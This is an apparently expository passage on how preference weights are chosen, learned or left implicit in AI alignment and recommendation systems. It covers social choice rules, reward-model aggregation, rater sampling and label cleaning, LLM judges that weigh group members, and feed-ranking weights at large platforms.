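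APPA involves all three decisions. The survey's list of countries determined standing, a distance formula and a model of each country's opinions determined measurement, and the temperature and fairness threshold determined much of the aggregation. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), Gabriel agrees with Baum that social choice processes seem unable to settle such questions by themselves.

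In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Kevin Baum and Slavkovik (2025) go further, arguing that choosing an aggregation procedure is itself a moral decision. They hold that a designer who replaces moral reasoning with people's pooled preferences still makes a moral decision, but one that is harder to see. Their example is software that must decide whether to remove a famous Vietnam War photograph of a naked child fleeing a napalm attack. Removing it has one consideration in its favour, the protection of children, and one against, the loss of a historical document. Leaving it up has two in its favour and one against. If the software counts favourable considerations, the photograph stays. If it compares only the most decisive consideration for each option, the two options tie. If any unfavourable consideration is a veto, neither option may be permissible.

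They also question whether every participant should count equally. A doctor's judgment may deserve priority in a hospital, and a person who objects to nudity might reasonably expect their own phone to follow their view instead of an average of everyone's.

These arguments establish that designers make a choice with moral consequences, but not that they must base it on their own values. A legislature may already have made that choice, and *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023) suggests that a legal duty, such as a trustee's duty of impartiality, could limit which aggregation functions are acceptable. The engineer would then be applying someone else's value judgment.

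### When weights measure competence

Some weights do seem to be technical. If three inspectors each say whether a batch of donated food is safe, they are not expressing preferences. The food is safe or it isn't, and the natural goal is to be right as often as possible. In 1982 the economists Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush worked out the best weights for this kind of problem. If an inspector is right with probability p, then

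weight = log(p / (1 − p))

The formula follows from the rules of probability. If safe and unsafe are equally likely at the start and the inspectors err independently, each vote multiplies the odds in favour of its answer by p / (1 − p). Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the group should choose the side with the larger total weight.

Suppose one of three inspectors is right 90% of the time and the other two 60%. Their weights are 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41, so the group should follow the best inspector even when both others disagree, and it will be right 90% of the time. A simple majority would be right only 79% of the time. If the two weaker inspectors improve to 80%, their weights rise to 1.39 each, so together they outvote the best inspector, and the group is right about 93% of the time. Using equal weights in the first case out of respect for the inspectors would let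 more bad food through for no good reason.

This argument succeeds where its assumptions hold, as they do for some of raters' work on language models, such as checking whether a statement is true. Even then, if passing bad food is worse than discarding good food, someone still has to judge how much worse.

It fails for preferences because when C gives X a 0.2, C isn't making an estimate that could turn out wrong. Under the formula, an inspector who is right only 40% of the time gets a weight of −0.41, so a vote from that inspector counts against the option it supports. That makes sense for food safety, but it would be absurd to treat a constituency's preferences this way. *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (Berker, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) warns that assuming a ground truth may be fundamentally flawed where people have legitimate differences of opinion, and gives AI alignment as an example.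 If a company measures raters' competence by how often they agree with the majority, a minority with different tastes will look incompetent and lose weight.

### By-products of a justified objective

A defender of learned weights can accept all this and still deny that the weights need a justification of their own. Suppose the agency openly defends max-min by arguing that a public body should look after whoever it serves worst. The weights are then only Lagrange multipliers, by-products of the calculation, and B's low weight does not mean that B matters less. Similarly, a parliament that passes an income tax doesn't have to foresee or defend each taxpayer's bill. If the objective is right and the arithmetic is correct, it is unclear what else needs justifying.

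This is a good argument, and it answers some complaints. For example, someone who cares about the worst-off has no reason to object that C's weight fell to zero when the agency dropped Y from its list, because C was then the best-served group.

The principle "look after the worst-off" does not determine the weights until someone adds a scale, a list of groups and a list of options. Multiplying C's scores by 1.25 changed the lottery even though the principle stayed the same. So the agency has to justify the complete objective, including settings that its engineers may regard as routine.

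Unforeseen results can also be evidence against the objective. Giving equal weight to income, health and education was a defensible principle, but it implied that a year of life was worth more than twenty times as much in Belgium as in Côte d'Ivoire. The economist Martin Ravallion examined such trade-offs in 1997 and objected that nobody had made the value judgments behind them explicit. Someone who learns of these trade-offs can reasonably conclude that the principle should be revised.

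Justifying the objective is enough only if someone also checks the weights it produced. That means finding out what caused the surprising ones and asking whether the original reason for the objective still applies. Designers use an optimizer because they can't foresee every weight, so requiring them to do so would be too strict. If C has a high weight because the agency serves it badly, the reason still applies, but it doesn't if the weight is high because C's members are harsh graders, even though the objective and the arithmetic are the same in both cases.

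### A rule for choosing the rule

Perhaps a procedure could choose the aggregation rule too. Berker and colleagues design one called a rule picking rule. It splits the voters at random into two halves, applies every candidate rule to each half, and measures how much the two resulting rankings differ. It repeats this for many splits and selects the rule whose two rankings differ least on average. They reason that a good rule should give similar results if the vote were repeated with different people.

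In the worked example, a third of the voters rank three candidates a, b, c, a third rank them a, c, b, and a third rank them b, c, a. Each candidate comes last on a third of the ballots, so when the ballots are split in half, the ranking from a rule that counts last places depends on which ballots happen to fall in each half. A rule that counts first places usually ranks a first and c last in both halves, so the procedure selects it.

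The procedure has two advantages. If everyone adopts it before the votes come in, an incumbent cannot switch to whichever rule would win the election, and earlier studies found that voters often favour rules that help their own candidates. It can also select different rules for different data. In 21 of 25 American city elections, at least one rule produced no disagreement between the halves, but the rule varied between elections.

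Still, consistency is a value that competes with others. Berker and colleagues also tried the method on reviews of 119 proposals for telescope time, using a scale on which 0 means the two halves gave identical rankings and 1 means they gave opposite ones. Averaging the reviewers' scores gave 0.364, the best result. Ranking proposals by their lowest score gave 0.444, the worst of the six methods. Ranking by the lowest score is the max-min rule with reviewers in place of groups, and it is unstable because a single harsh review can decide the outcome. Anyone who chose a method for its consistency here would have rejected max-min without discussing the worst-off.

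Someone also has to choose the candidate rules beforehand. A rule that ignores the votes and always returns the same ranking is perfectly consistent, so Berker and colleagues exclude it by admitting only rules that treat all alternatives alike. They also require rules to treat all voters alike, so extra weight for a small group is ruled out before any ballots are examined. Choosing a method for picking rules then raises the same problem as choosing a rule. They prove that no rule-picking rule that treats voters alike can have three attractive properties at once, one of which is that a rule suited to each of two electorates should also suit them combined. Their own method lacks that property, and their argument that it matters less than the others is also a judgment.

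### Sum or product?

If a judgment is unavoidable, designers could at least ask the public to make it. In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) tested whether people prefer the sum of utilities or their product. They asked American adults to choose the best compromise from an imaginary health department's three proposals, which affected three groups of equal size. In one scenario, a proposal cut the average cost of a medical visit by $1 for one group and $101 for each of the others, while another cut it by $51 for everyone. The unequal proposal has the higher sum, 203 to 153, but the equal one has the higher product, 132,651 to 10,201.

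When the two rules disagreed, participants mostly chose the proposal favoured by the product. When they saw only the numbers, 116 of 216 answers matched the product, 37 matched the sum, and the rest were for the third proposal. When they also saw charts, between 145 and 165 of 216 matched the product. The charts probably helped people understand the question, because when both rules favoured the same proposal, only 56 of 132 answers were for it without charts, compared with 85 or more with them. Moore and colleagues also found that people preferred the product to the max-min rule and to a sum with a penalty for inequality, wherever those rules recommended a different proposal.

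The findings undermine a common defence of the sum, that it is the obvious and neutral default. They also give a designer who uses the product instead reason to expect people to find its results acceptable. Decancq and Lugo would call this hybrid weighting, since it uses people's own valuations.

The survey answers cannot show that the product is right. Most participants could be mistaken about fairness or thinking only of people like themselves, and a survey in another country might give different results. Because every group was the same size, the answers also don't show whether a group of 60% should count six times as much as a group of 10%. Participants saw outcomes in dollars, days, minutes or years, which mean the same for every group, so they didn't have to decide whether one group's 0.5 equals another's.

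The product also depends on a hidden choice, the starting point from which gains are measured. Rescaling a group's scores doesn't change which option wins, but moving the starting point can. Suppose an earlier reform had already saved every group $100 per visit and the department counted the total savings. The options would then be 101, 201 and 201, or 151 for everyone. Their products are about 4.08 million and 3.44 million, so the unequal proposal would now win. Moore and colleagues measured gains from the present situation, which is a natural starting point, but a group that fares badly under it might want a different one.

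### What "unexamined" means

Weights can embody a value judgment that nobody consciously made. A choice about weights is unexamined if no one stated it, considered alternatives or gave reasons for it. It is partly examined if people did only some of these things.

The 1981 Labour conference stated its weights and chose them over two rival proposals, so its choice was examined. Srewa and colleagues stated APPA's temperature but put off a fuller search of the alternatives, so that choice was partly examined. When a company trains a single reward model and nobody asks how many comparisons came from each group, the implicit weights are unexamined.

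When weights are learned, the choice to examine is the whole objective, including its groups, scales and settings. A team examines this choice by stating each part, comparing it with alternatives and giving reasons, which should take account of the resulting weights. A team that defends max-min in principle but never looks at the weights it produces has examined only part of its choice.

A weight can meet the definition without being good. A committee can examine a choice at length and still settle on an indefensible weight, and an unexamined weight may happen to be fair. The definition also does not require the examination to be public, so a company could meet it in a private meeting that outsiders have no way of knowing about. Decancq and Lugo (2008), in *Setting Weights in Multidimensional Indices of Well-being and Deprivation*, go further and want weights to be explicit and clear enough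 for the public to scrutinise.

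## What weights do language models apply when nobody has set any?

When a company trains one reward model on everybody's comparisons, a group's implicit weight only roughly matches its share of those comparisons. The two sometimes differ widely, because a comparison records which output someone preferred but not how strongly they preferred it.

### One reward model and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what a single reward model learns from people who disagree. If every pair of outputs comes up equally often, the model ranks outputs by their Borda count, which here means the share of comparisons an output wins, averaged over its rivals. This is because fitting the model adjusts the scores until each output's predicted average win rate matches its actual one, and a higher win rate requires a higher score.

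Suppose the agency with three groups asks residents to compare X, Y and Z in pairs. It samples each group in proportion to its population, and everyone picks the option they rate higher.

| Option | Preferred to X by | Preferred to Y by | Preferred to Z by | Borda score | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | – | 60% | 60% | 0.60 | **0.68** |
| Y | 40% | – | 90% | **0.65** | 0.61 |
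| Z | 40% | 10% | – | 0.25 | 0.51 |

The reward model ranks Y first, even though X has the highest average satisfaction and beats each rival by 60 to 40. Y wins because both A and B prefer it to Z. If B and C split the remaining weight three to one, a weighted sum would choose Y only if A's weight were below 48%. A therefore has less influence than its share of the comparisons would lead one to expect. If the agency never showed anyone Z, X would win, so whoever picks the outputs for comparison affects how much each group counts.

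Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters can also gain by lying. If just over a sixth of A's members falsely said they preferred Z to Y, Y's score would drop below 0.60 and X would win.

In their main example, a minority loses out. A company trains a chatbot to advise high school students on college admissions, and asks its customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Suppose 80% of the customers have high incomes and lose 0.1 in satisfaction when the chatbot mentions the grant, while the other 20% gain 0.9. Mentioning the grant raises average satisfaction by 0.1 but loses 80% of the comparisons, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Shapira, Xiong and Singh, in a summary of their research at Carnegie Mellon University, call what a single reward model learns a "majoritarian compromise". That description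 fits the Pell Grant example but not the agency's case, where the majority's first choice loses.

The Borda ranking matches the ranking by average satisfaction if people's disagreements follow the same random pattern for every output. But Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic method using only anonymous comparisons can recover that ranking in every case, however many it collects.

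Ignoring intensity has advantages too. The Borda count uses an option's position on each person's list instead of that person's satisfaction with it, so nobody gains influence just by having extreme feelings. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. The Borda count also removes the problem of harsh graders, since multiplying all of C's scores by 1.25 doesn't change any of C's comparisons.

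### How much satisfaction this can cost

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) use a measure called distortion for the loss in average user satisfaction. They divide the highest average a model could have achieved, if its designers had known everyone's true satisfaction, by the average it does achieve, and take the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 2 means that users in the worst-case population get, on average, half the satisfaction that was possible.

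In their setup, satisfaction runs from 0 to 1 and people choose somewhat randomly. The probability that someone picks the better of two outputs rises with the gap between them, and a number β sets how steeply. With a low β, people often pick the worse output, but how often they do so reveals how small the gap is. With a high β, they nearly always pick the better one, so a large gap and a small gap look much the same. If each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

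(β / 2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

once there are many outputs to choose from. The square of this quantity is an upper limit on the distortion of the Borda count, and so of RLHF when nothing holds the model near its starting point.

| β | Chance of picking an output that is better by a full point | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper limit for the Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
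| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The proof uses a small minority with intense preferences. Suppose β is 5 and a fifth of users get a satisfaction of 1 from one special answer and 0 from all the others. The remaining users get 0 from the special answer and 0.1 from each of the others. The minority almost always picks the special answer, while the majority, for whom little is at stake, rejects it only 62% of the time, so it wins half its comparisons overall. Comparisons between any two of the other answers also split evenly, because every user is indifferent between them. The data therefore look like coin tosses, and no method can find the special answer except by luck. Yet its average satisfaction is 0.20, compared with 0.08 for each of the others.

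RLHF can do much worse than this when it has to keep the model close to its starting point, as it normally does. Gölz and colleagues construct cases in which its distortion grows exponentially with β. Raters in these cases mostly compare two answers with a third that the model hardly ever gives. The reward model fits those comparisons well but ranks the other two answers in the wrong order, and those two are the only ones the model can realistically give. Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative to RLHF, avoids this problem. It looks for a model that no other permitted model would beat in more than half of comparisons, and it has the lowest distortion in the table whether or not the model has to stay near its starting point.

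These results describe the worst possible population, so they don't show how much satisfaction real systems lose. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, took ratings of four coffees from 3,369 people, simulated one comparison per person in the training data, and checked the results against ratings they had held back. With Nash learning, the worst-served of six overlapping groups had a distortion of 1.28 on average, which means the best single policy for that group would have given it 28% more satisfaction. Picking a coffee almost at random was better for the worst-served group, with a distortion of 1.12. Training on everyone's comparisons raised average satisfaction in the population but lowered it in several of the groups.

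Their own method brought the figure down to 1.08 by serving different coffees to different groups. On ratings of written answers that a language model produced while imitating various personas, it reached 1.07, against 1.36 for Nash learning. This approach avoids the problem when a system can recognise its users and give them different answers, but the agency can't use it because it has to choose one option for everybody. Brodkey and colleagues also chose the coffee groups partly by judgment, after looking at some of the data, and included groups whose tastes differed from the average.

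### Who gets to rate

The Borda count does not adjust for the mix of raters. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes a project in which more than 13,000 volunteers contributed training data in 35 languages. Half of the data was in English, 20% in German and 10% in Spanish. German speakers counted twice as much as Spanish speakers because more of them volunteered, not because anyone chose that weighting. Volunteer projects tend to attract researchers, AI enthusiasts and people from industrialised countries. Some developers recruit more deliberately. Meta recruited 15,000 people in five countries through the polling company YouGov for its Community Alignment dataset, though this still leaves out people in all other countries.

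Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, tried to correct the mix of raters after the ratings had been collected. They used sortition, the lottery that organisers use to pick members of citizens' assemblies. From the raters in PRISM, a public dataset that includes their demographics, they drew a panel of 145 people, with quotas for age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, employment and marital status that approximately match US adults. Among the lotteries that satisfy these quotas, they used the one that maximises the smallest chance any rater has of being selected.

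They then trained some models on only the panel's comparisons and others on everybody's. In the second method, they weighted each rater by their probability of being drawn, so people from scarce groups counted for more. Both methods divide each rater's influence by the number of comparisons they supplied. Otherwise someone who rated 200 pairs would count 20 times as much as someone who rated 10.

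Sana and colleagues tested the models against 75 principles drawn up by a representative panel of Americans. The models trained on a panel of raters chosen by lottery matched the principles best under all six methods of combining the results, and the weighted models beat those trained on the unweighted data. The gains grew with model size. This is decent evidence that the mix of raters affects behaviour, but the panel's lead over weighting is puzzling. Sana and colleagues prove that weighting everyone by their probability of selection has the same objective as training on a panel, averaged over all the panels the lottery might draw. They drew only one panel for the main experiments, so its lead could partly be due to chance. Its members also came from several countries and matched Americans only on the seven attributes.

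How representative the raters should be depends on their role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles. Raters may extend the designers' own judgment, provide evidence about some question of fact or morality, or have authority to decide on behalf of the public. In the first role, it makes no sense to complain that raters are unrepresentative, since they are applying the designers' standards. In the third, an unrepresentative pool is unfair in much the same way as an unrepresentative parliament. The paper also separates representativeness from diversity. A pool that mirrors the population may contain too few members of a small group for them to have any influence, so someone who cares about diversity might want to recruit more of them than a representative pool would include.

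Sampling still matters when a rule explicitly protects the worst-off group. In experiments in *SharedRep-RLHF*, max-min training served the minority worse as its share of the data shrank. The rule can give a group all the weight, but it still relies on an estimate of that group's preferences based on the available comparisons.

### When disagreement looks like error

Companies often clean their data before training, and this can change the weights again. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* that many datasets collect several votes on each pair of outputs and keep only the majority's choice. If the agency did this with large panels, its three labels would be that X beats Y, X beats Z and Y beats Z, which are exactly A's preferences. The reward model would now put X first instead of Y. The cleaning would have raised A's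 effective weight to 100%, since B and C could reverse all their answers without changing a label.

More sophisticated methods estimate how reliable each rater is. Dawid and Skene published the classic version in 1979. In outline, a program first guesses the correct label for every item, for instance by majority vote. It then checks how often each rater agrees with those guesses, recounts the votes with more weight on the raters who agree more often, and repeats the process until the labels stop changing. This is sensible for a question with a correct answer, for the reasons Nitzan and Paroush gave.

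Suppose instead that raters judge whether jokes are offensive, and a minority of them consistently disagrees with the majority about 30% of the jokes. The program estimates that the minority's raters are right 70% of the time and the majority's, say, 95%. In the simplest version of the method, the formula log(p / (1 − p)) then gives each minority rater a weight of 0.85 and each majority rater 2.94. If three minority raters and one majority rater see the same joke and disagree, the three have a combined weight of only 2.54, so the program chooses the majority rater's answer, even though the minority raters may have made no mistakes.

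Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) tested this in *NUTMEG* with simulated raters whose true opinions they knew. They divided 150 raters into a majority of 80% and a minority of 20%, had them label 500 items, and varied the share of items on which the two groups truly disagreed. Five standard methods, including Dawid and Skene's, stayed accurate about the majority's opinion throughout, but got the minority's opinion wrong more often as disagreement became more common.

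The methods also estimate raters' competence poorly. Estimates from MACE, a popular descendant of Dawid and Skene's model, had a correlation of 0.58 with the raters' true competence. Ivey and colleagues' own method, NUTMEG, reached 0.81 by allowing each group to have its own correct answer. A company that relies on the older methods could mistake raters who disagree for careless ones.

NUTMEG requires each rater's group as an input, and it assumes that everyone within a group would agree if they paid attention. It also produces one label per group, so anyone who needs a single label still has to decide how much each group counts.

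Researchers have good evidence that disagreement among raters isn't only noise, although it has long been treated that way in machine learning. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of how people label sexism in Arabic dialects, cites earlier work in which disagreement persisted as researchers collected more ratings. If the disagreement were only noise, the extra ratings should have resolved it. Treating all disagreement as meaningful would also be a mistake, because some raters click at random, and a method that keeps every vote gives weight to theirs.

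### Several reward models instead of one

Halpern and colleagues propose preserving disagreement among raters by training a small set of reward models and giving each a share of the total weight. They call the set pairwise calibrated if, for any two answers, the models that score the first higher have a combined weight equal to the share of raters who prefer it. A single reward model can't do this when raters disagree. If 63% of raters prefer an answer, a single model is off by 37 percentage points if it scores that answer higher and by 63 if it doesn't.

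In the agency's case, three reward models with shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, each reproducing one group's preferences, would be perfectly calibrated. The method does not require knowing the groups, because it uses only the vote shares. Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of reward models needed depends on the acceptable error, not on the number of people. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable unless P equals NP, so they build an approximate one by adding reward models one at a time, training each on the errors that remain.

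They tried this on four datasets, and the size of the majorities shows how much disagreement there is to lose.

| Dataset | Pairs of answers | Average share of votes for the majority's choice |
|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | 63% |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | 74% |
| PersonalLLM (votes simulated by models) | 263,256 | 76% |
| Reddit TL;DR | 3,217 | 84% |

On all four, two to four reward models matched the vote shares better than any single reward model could, even one that always predicted the majority correctly. The improvement mostly levelled off at around six models.

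The method reproduces whatever mix of raters the company recruited, so a skewed pool produces a skewed set of reward models. Many different mixtures of opinion can also produce the same vote shares, so the reward models need not correspond to any real groups. Someone also has to decide how to use them. A system could show the user several answers, let users pick a reward model, or choose one at random in proportion to its share. With random selection, the agency would choose X 60% of the time, Y 30% and Z 10%. If the agency wants one final decision instead, it has to combine the reward models, which again requires weights.

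### Judges that weigh people as they score

Training fixes the weights discussed so far before anyone uses the model. But people also ask language models to reconcile several people's wishes on the spot, such as when planning a group holiday. Developers who want to train a model for this often have another language model judge the plans and use its scores as the reward. The judge has to decide how well a plan suits each traveller and how much weight to give each traveller, usually without instructions on the weighting.

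In *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how consistently judges do this. They wrote 60 travel plans of varying quality for groups of two, three, five or eight people. They made 55 versions of each plan that changed only the presentation, such as the wording, the formatting or the order in which the plan discussed the travellers. Three models, Qwen3.5-Plus, Gemini-3-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored the versions from 1 to 10. A consistent judge would give every version of a plan the same score.

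One plan described a weekend trip for a photographer, a person with limited mobility and someone on a tight schedule who wanted to see the popular sights. Changing only the order in which the plan discussed the three travelers moved Gemini's score from 3.5 to 5.5. DeepSeek's scores for five orders ranged from 3.5 to 8.3. Gemini gave the same score whenever the researchers repeated an input, so its shift can't be random variation.

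For medium- and high-quality plans, the variance of the scores across versions rose from 0.59 with two travellers to 1.10 with eight. It did not rise for bad plans, probably because they all scored near the bottom of the scale.

To see how much of this came from the weights, Zheng and colleagues asked Gemini to write down a satisfaction score and a weight for each traveller. The weights changed between versions of the same plan, although nothing about the travellers had changed. In one case with five travellers, Gemini gave more weight than usual to two people whom the plan served badly and less to the other three. The change in weights alone lowered the plan's score from about 4.4 to 3.7.

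Drifting weights explained only 2% to 7% of the total variance, and most of the rest came from changes in the satisfaction scores. So the weights are a small part of the problem on average, but they can matter a lot for a particular plan. With eight travellers, the drift typically moved a plan's score by 14% of the standard deviation between versions, and in 5% of cases by 38% or more. That can be enough to reverse the order of two similar plans, so that training rewards the wrong one. The effect is less clear when a judge gives only an overall score. Zheng and colleagues model this judge as multiplying satisfaction scores by weights, but Gemini wrote down weights because they asked for them, and it may not use any when nobody asks.

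The proposed remedy, DecompR, fixes the weights before the judge receives any plan. A program reads the travellers' requests and gives each person a difficulty score, which rises with the number of strict requirements, softer preferences and conflicts with other travellers. A softmax formula like the one in APPA turns these scores into weights. The judge then rates the plan for one traveller at a time, and the program adds up the results.

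In their illustration, traveller A has four strict requirements and two preferences, B has only two preferences, and C has two of each. At the illustration's temperature of 2, their weights are 67%, 9% and 24%. A plan that satisfies them at 0.40, 0.95 and 0.80 scores 0.55, compared with 0.72 under equal weights, because it least satisfies A, who has the most requirements and therefore the most weight. At a temperature of 5, which Zheng and colleagues used for training, A's weight would be 47% and the plan would score 0.64.

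Fixing the weights made scores more stable. With eight travellers and the same satisfaction scores, the variance was 0.96 when Gemini chose the weights, 0.75 with DecompR's weights and 0.72 with equal weights. Zheng and colleagues then used DecompR's scores to train a model and tested it on 650 travel-planning tasks, where it scored 7.07 for group utility and 49.8 for group fairness. A model they trained on a judge's overall scores got 6.50 and 46.4, and the original model got 6.17 and 48.1.

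This doesn't show that DecompR's weights are right, or even that they caused the improvement. DecompR also rated each traveller separately and checked many facts with software, and Zheng and colleagues did not isolate the effect of the weights by training a model with the same ratings but equal weights. The weights also favour travellers who make more demands. If B added two strict requirements to the list, B's weight in the illustration would rise from 9% to 21%. But a fixed weight at least gives the travellers something definite to object to, unlike a judge whose weights change with the order of the paragraphs.

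### Who chooses the rule when two people disagree?

Zheng and colleagues examined models that score plans, while Du examined models that make the decision and varied who had the authority to choose the aggregation rule. Each of Du's cases gave a model two people's numerical ratings of five options and asked for a joint recommendation. Du created 1,000 cases from random ratings between 0 and 10 and another 1,000 from real film ratings. In 600 cases in each set, the option with the highest total rating differed from the option with the highest minimum rating.

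GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus each answered every case under three sets of instructions, producing 18,000 responses. The first set gave no guidance on how to combine the ratings. The second told the model not to decide how to trade one person off against the other, and to consult the user if reasonable approaches would lead to different choices. The third authorised the model to choose a reasonable approach and asked it to explain the choice briefly.

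When no rule was specified and the two rules conflicted, the models nearly always recommended one option. GPT did so in 93.3% of these cases, Qwen in 96.1% and Claude in 97.9%. When the user kept the choice, the models almost always explained which approach led to which option and asked the user to choose. Claude and Qwen never committed to an option in this condition, and GPT did so once in 1,200 cases. When the user delegated the choice, all three committed every time.

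When the user kept control, the models still usually recommended the option that both people liked best, if there was one. GPT did so every time, Claude 98.5% of the time and Qwen 82.8%. The models differed much more when the two people had different favourites but both rules selected the same option. Claude made a recommendation in 65.3% of those cases, Qwen in 20.3% and GPT in 1.0%. GPT's low rate is defensible, since a third reasonable rule might have selected a different option.

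In one of the conflict cases, the first person rated option C at 1 and the second rated it at 9, while both rated option D at 4. C has the higher total, 10 against 8, but D has the higher minimum. After the user delegated the choice, GPT and Qwen recommended C and Claude recommended D. In a weighted sum, D beats C only if the first person has more than 62.5% of the weight. Neither user had asked for such a weighting or for equal weights.

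The table shows how often each model recommended the option with the highest total. Nearly all other recommendations were for the option with the highest minimum.

| Model | Random ratings, no rule specified | Random ratings, choice delegated | Film ratings, no rule specified | Film ratings, choice delegated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 79.2% | 55.6% | 58.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.9% | 52.8% | 26.9% | 40.5% |
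| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 59.2% | 81.0% | 60.9% | 86.0% |

These differences aren't due to poor arithmetic, because the models selected the correct option in all 1,500 trials when Du told them which rule to use. The individual models don't follow a settled rule either. GPT overwhelmingly favoured the highest total with random ratings, but only slightly with film ratings. When Du repeated an identical prompt, the recommended option changed in 8% of cases for GPT, 10% for Qwen and 20% for Claude. When Du presented the same numbers as a choice of restaurant, GPT and Qwen changed their recommendations more often, in 15% and 18% of cases.

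Only the third set of instructions asked for an explanation, so that request, rather than delegation, might account for some of the change between the columns. The experiment was also much simpler than most real disagreements, with two people, five options, explicit numerical ratings and a single exchange. The film ratings came from people who had watched and rated the films independently, not from people trying to agree on one. If a family described its holiday wishes in ordinary sentences, a model would have no totals or minimums to compare. It would have to estimate each person's satisfaction as well as choose how to combine the estimates.

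## How do online platforms set weights automatically?

A social media feed has room for only a few of the posts a platform could show, so the platform ranks them, usually with a formula. A model predicts how likely the user is to take various actions on seeing a post, such as replying to it, saving it or hiding it. The platform multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score(post) = w₁ × P(reply) + w₂ × P(save) + w₃ × P(hide) + …

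Hiding a post has a negative weight, and the post with the highest score goes to the top. The weights apply to signals rather than to groups of people, but they still affect how much each group counts.

### From signals to constituencies

Suppose a small platform has to choose between a commentator's post and an illustrator's for the top slot in its feed. A save has a weight of 1 and a hide has a weight of −20. The model makes the same predictions for everyone, and the scores are per 100 views.

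| Post | Replies | Saves | Hides | Score if a reply counts 1 | Score if a reply counts 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commentator's | 2% | 2% | 0.1% | 2.0 | **10.0** |
| Illustrator's | 0.5% | 6% | 0.1% | **4.5** | 6.5 |

Raising the weight on replies moves the slot from illustrators to commentators, and it can also hurt advertisers. If an advertisement competes in the same formula, with a 1% chance of a click and a weight of 8 on clicks, it scores 8. It gets the slot when the weight on replies is 1 but loses it when that weight is 5, even though the weight on advertising stays the same.

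Viewers influence which weight the platform keeps. Suppose it has 20 frequent users, who visit ten times a day, and 80 occasional users, who visit once. With illustrators at the top, half of each group's visits are worthwhile. With commentators at the top, 60% of frequent users' visits and 30% of occasional users' visits are worthwhile. A platform that counts worthwhile visits would prefer the commentators, by 144 visits to 140. If it averaged over people instead, the illustrators would win by 50% to 36%. Frequent users are a fifth of the people but make 71% of the visits, so counting visits implicitly gives them a weight of 71%.

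### Searching for the weights

By 2019, Facebook had automated part of the choice of weights for its News Feed. Letham and Bakshy (2019), in *Bayesian Optimization for Policy Search via Online-Offline Experimentation*, describe searches for better settings, each covering 10 to 20 weights and rules. A team chose one outcome to maximize, such as a measure of meaningful interactions, and set limits on three to five others. It also chose which parameters to tune and the range allowed for each. The optimizer then searched for the best values within those limits and ranges.

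Each live test used some of Facebook's traffic, so the optimizer had to learn from few of them. It began by testing 20 settings on real users and 100 in a simulator. It fit a statistical model to the results to predict how any other setting would perform and how uncertain that prediction was. It then used the model to pick promising settings, tried them in the simulator, and tested the best eight to ten on real users. The simulator tended to exaggerate effects, but the model could learn to correct for this. In a search over 13 parameters, most of the initial settings broke a limit, and none of the others beat the values engineers had tuned by hand. Later batches beat those values, after 40 live tests in total.

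A search like this ends with one set of weights, which can go out of date as soon as engineers change something else. YouTube's answer is to repeat the search on a schedule. Chang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ACT*, short for Automated Constraint Targeting, describe a system that reselects weights on a recurring basis, for example daily. People choose a primary metric, several secondary ones, and a minimum level for each secondary metric. The optimizer then finds the smallest weights that meet all the minimums:

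minimize w₁² + w₂² + …, subject to each secondary metric reaching its minimum

To test a set of weights without trying it on users, YouTube shows random pairs of videos in prominent positions for a small fraction of requests. It then takes the video in each pair that would score higher under the new weights and averages the metric over those videos.

Suppose one minimum requires new creators to win half of their pairings with established ones. In four such pairs, the main model puts the established creator ahead by 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30. A bonus of just over 0.10 for new creators is enough to meet the minimum, so that becomes their weight. If engineers retrain the model and the gaps become 0.10, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.40, the bonus rises to just over 0.25. If the retrained model already favours new creators in two of the pairs, the bonus is zero. The multipliers in the max-min problem behaved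 the same way, in that a group above the floor got no weight.

In this arrangement, people decide what result a group should get, and the optimizer computes the weight that produces it. A target result is easier to defend than a bare number. The method also works fairly well. Chang and colleagues ran a version of the main model that they knew would lower one secondary metric. The metric fell by 13.4% with a fixed weight and by 2.3% with ACT. They describe the metric only as a video property, so we can't tell which creators or viewers benefited.

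### Weights for each request

Pinterest's system picks two weights each time a user requests the home feed, one for saves and one for views of related Pins (the site's posts). Each weight has seven possible values, which makes 49 pairs. Zhou, He and colleagues (2026) describe the system in *A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping*. They object that manual tuning often takes weeks or months and then imposes the same trade-off on everyone.

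To gather training data, Pinterest used random pairs on up to 1.25% of requests. It recorded whether the user saved at least one Pin and whether they saw at least one related Pin. A neural network learned to predict both outcomes for each pair of weights from the user's history, device and time of visit. The system selects the pair with the highest value of

α × P(related view) + (1 − α) × P(save)

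People chose which two weights to tune, their ranges, and the two outcomes that count as success. They also set α, which fixes the trade-off between those outcomes, using a chart of estimated results for 25 values of α. They can change α without retraining anything. The optimizer chooses the pair of weights for each request.

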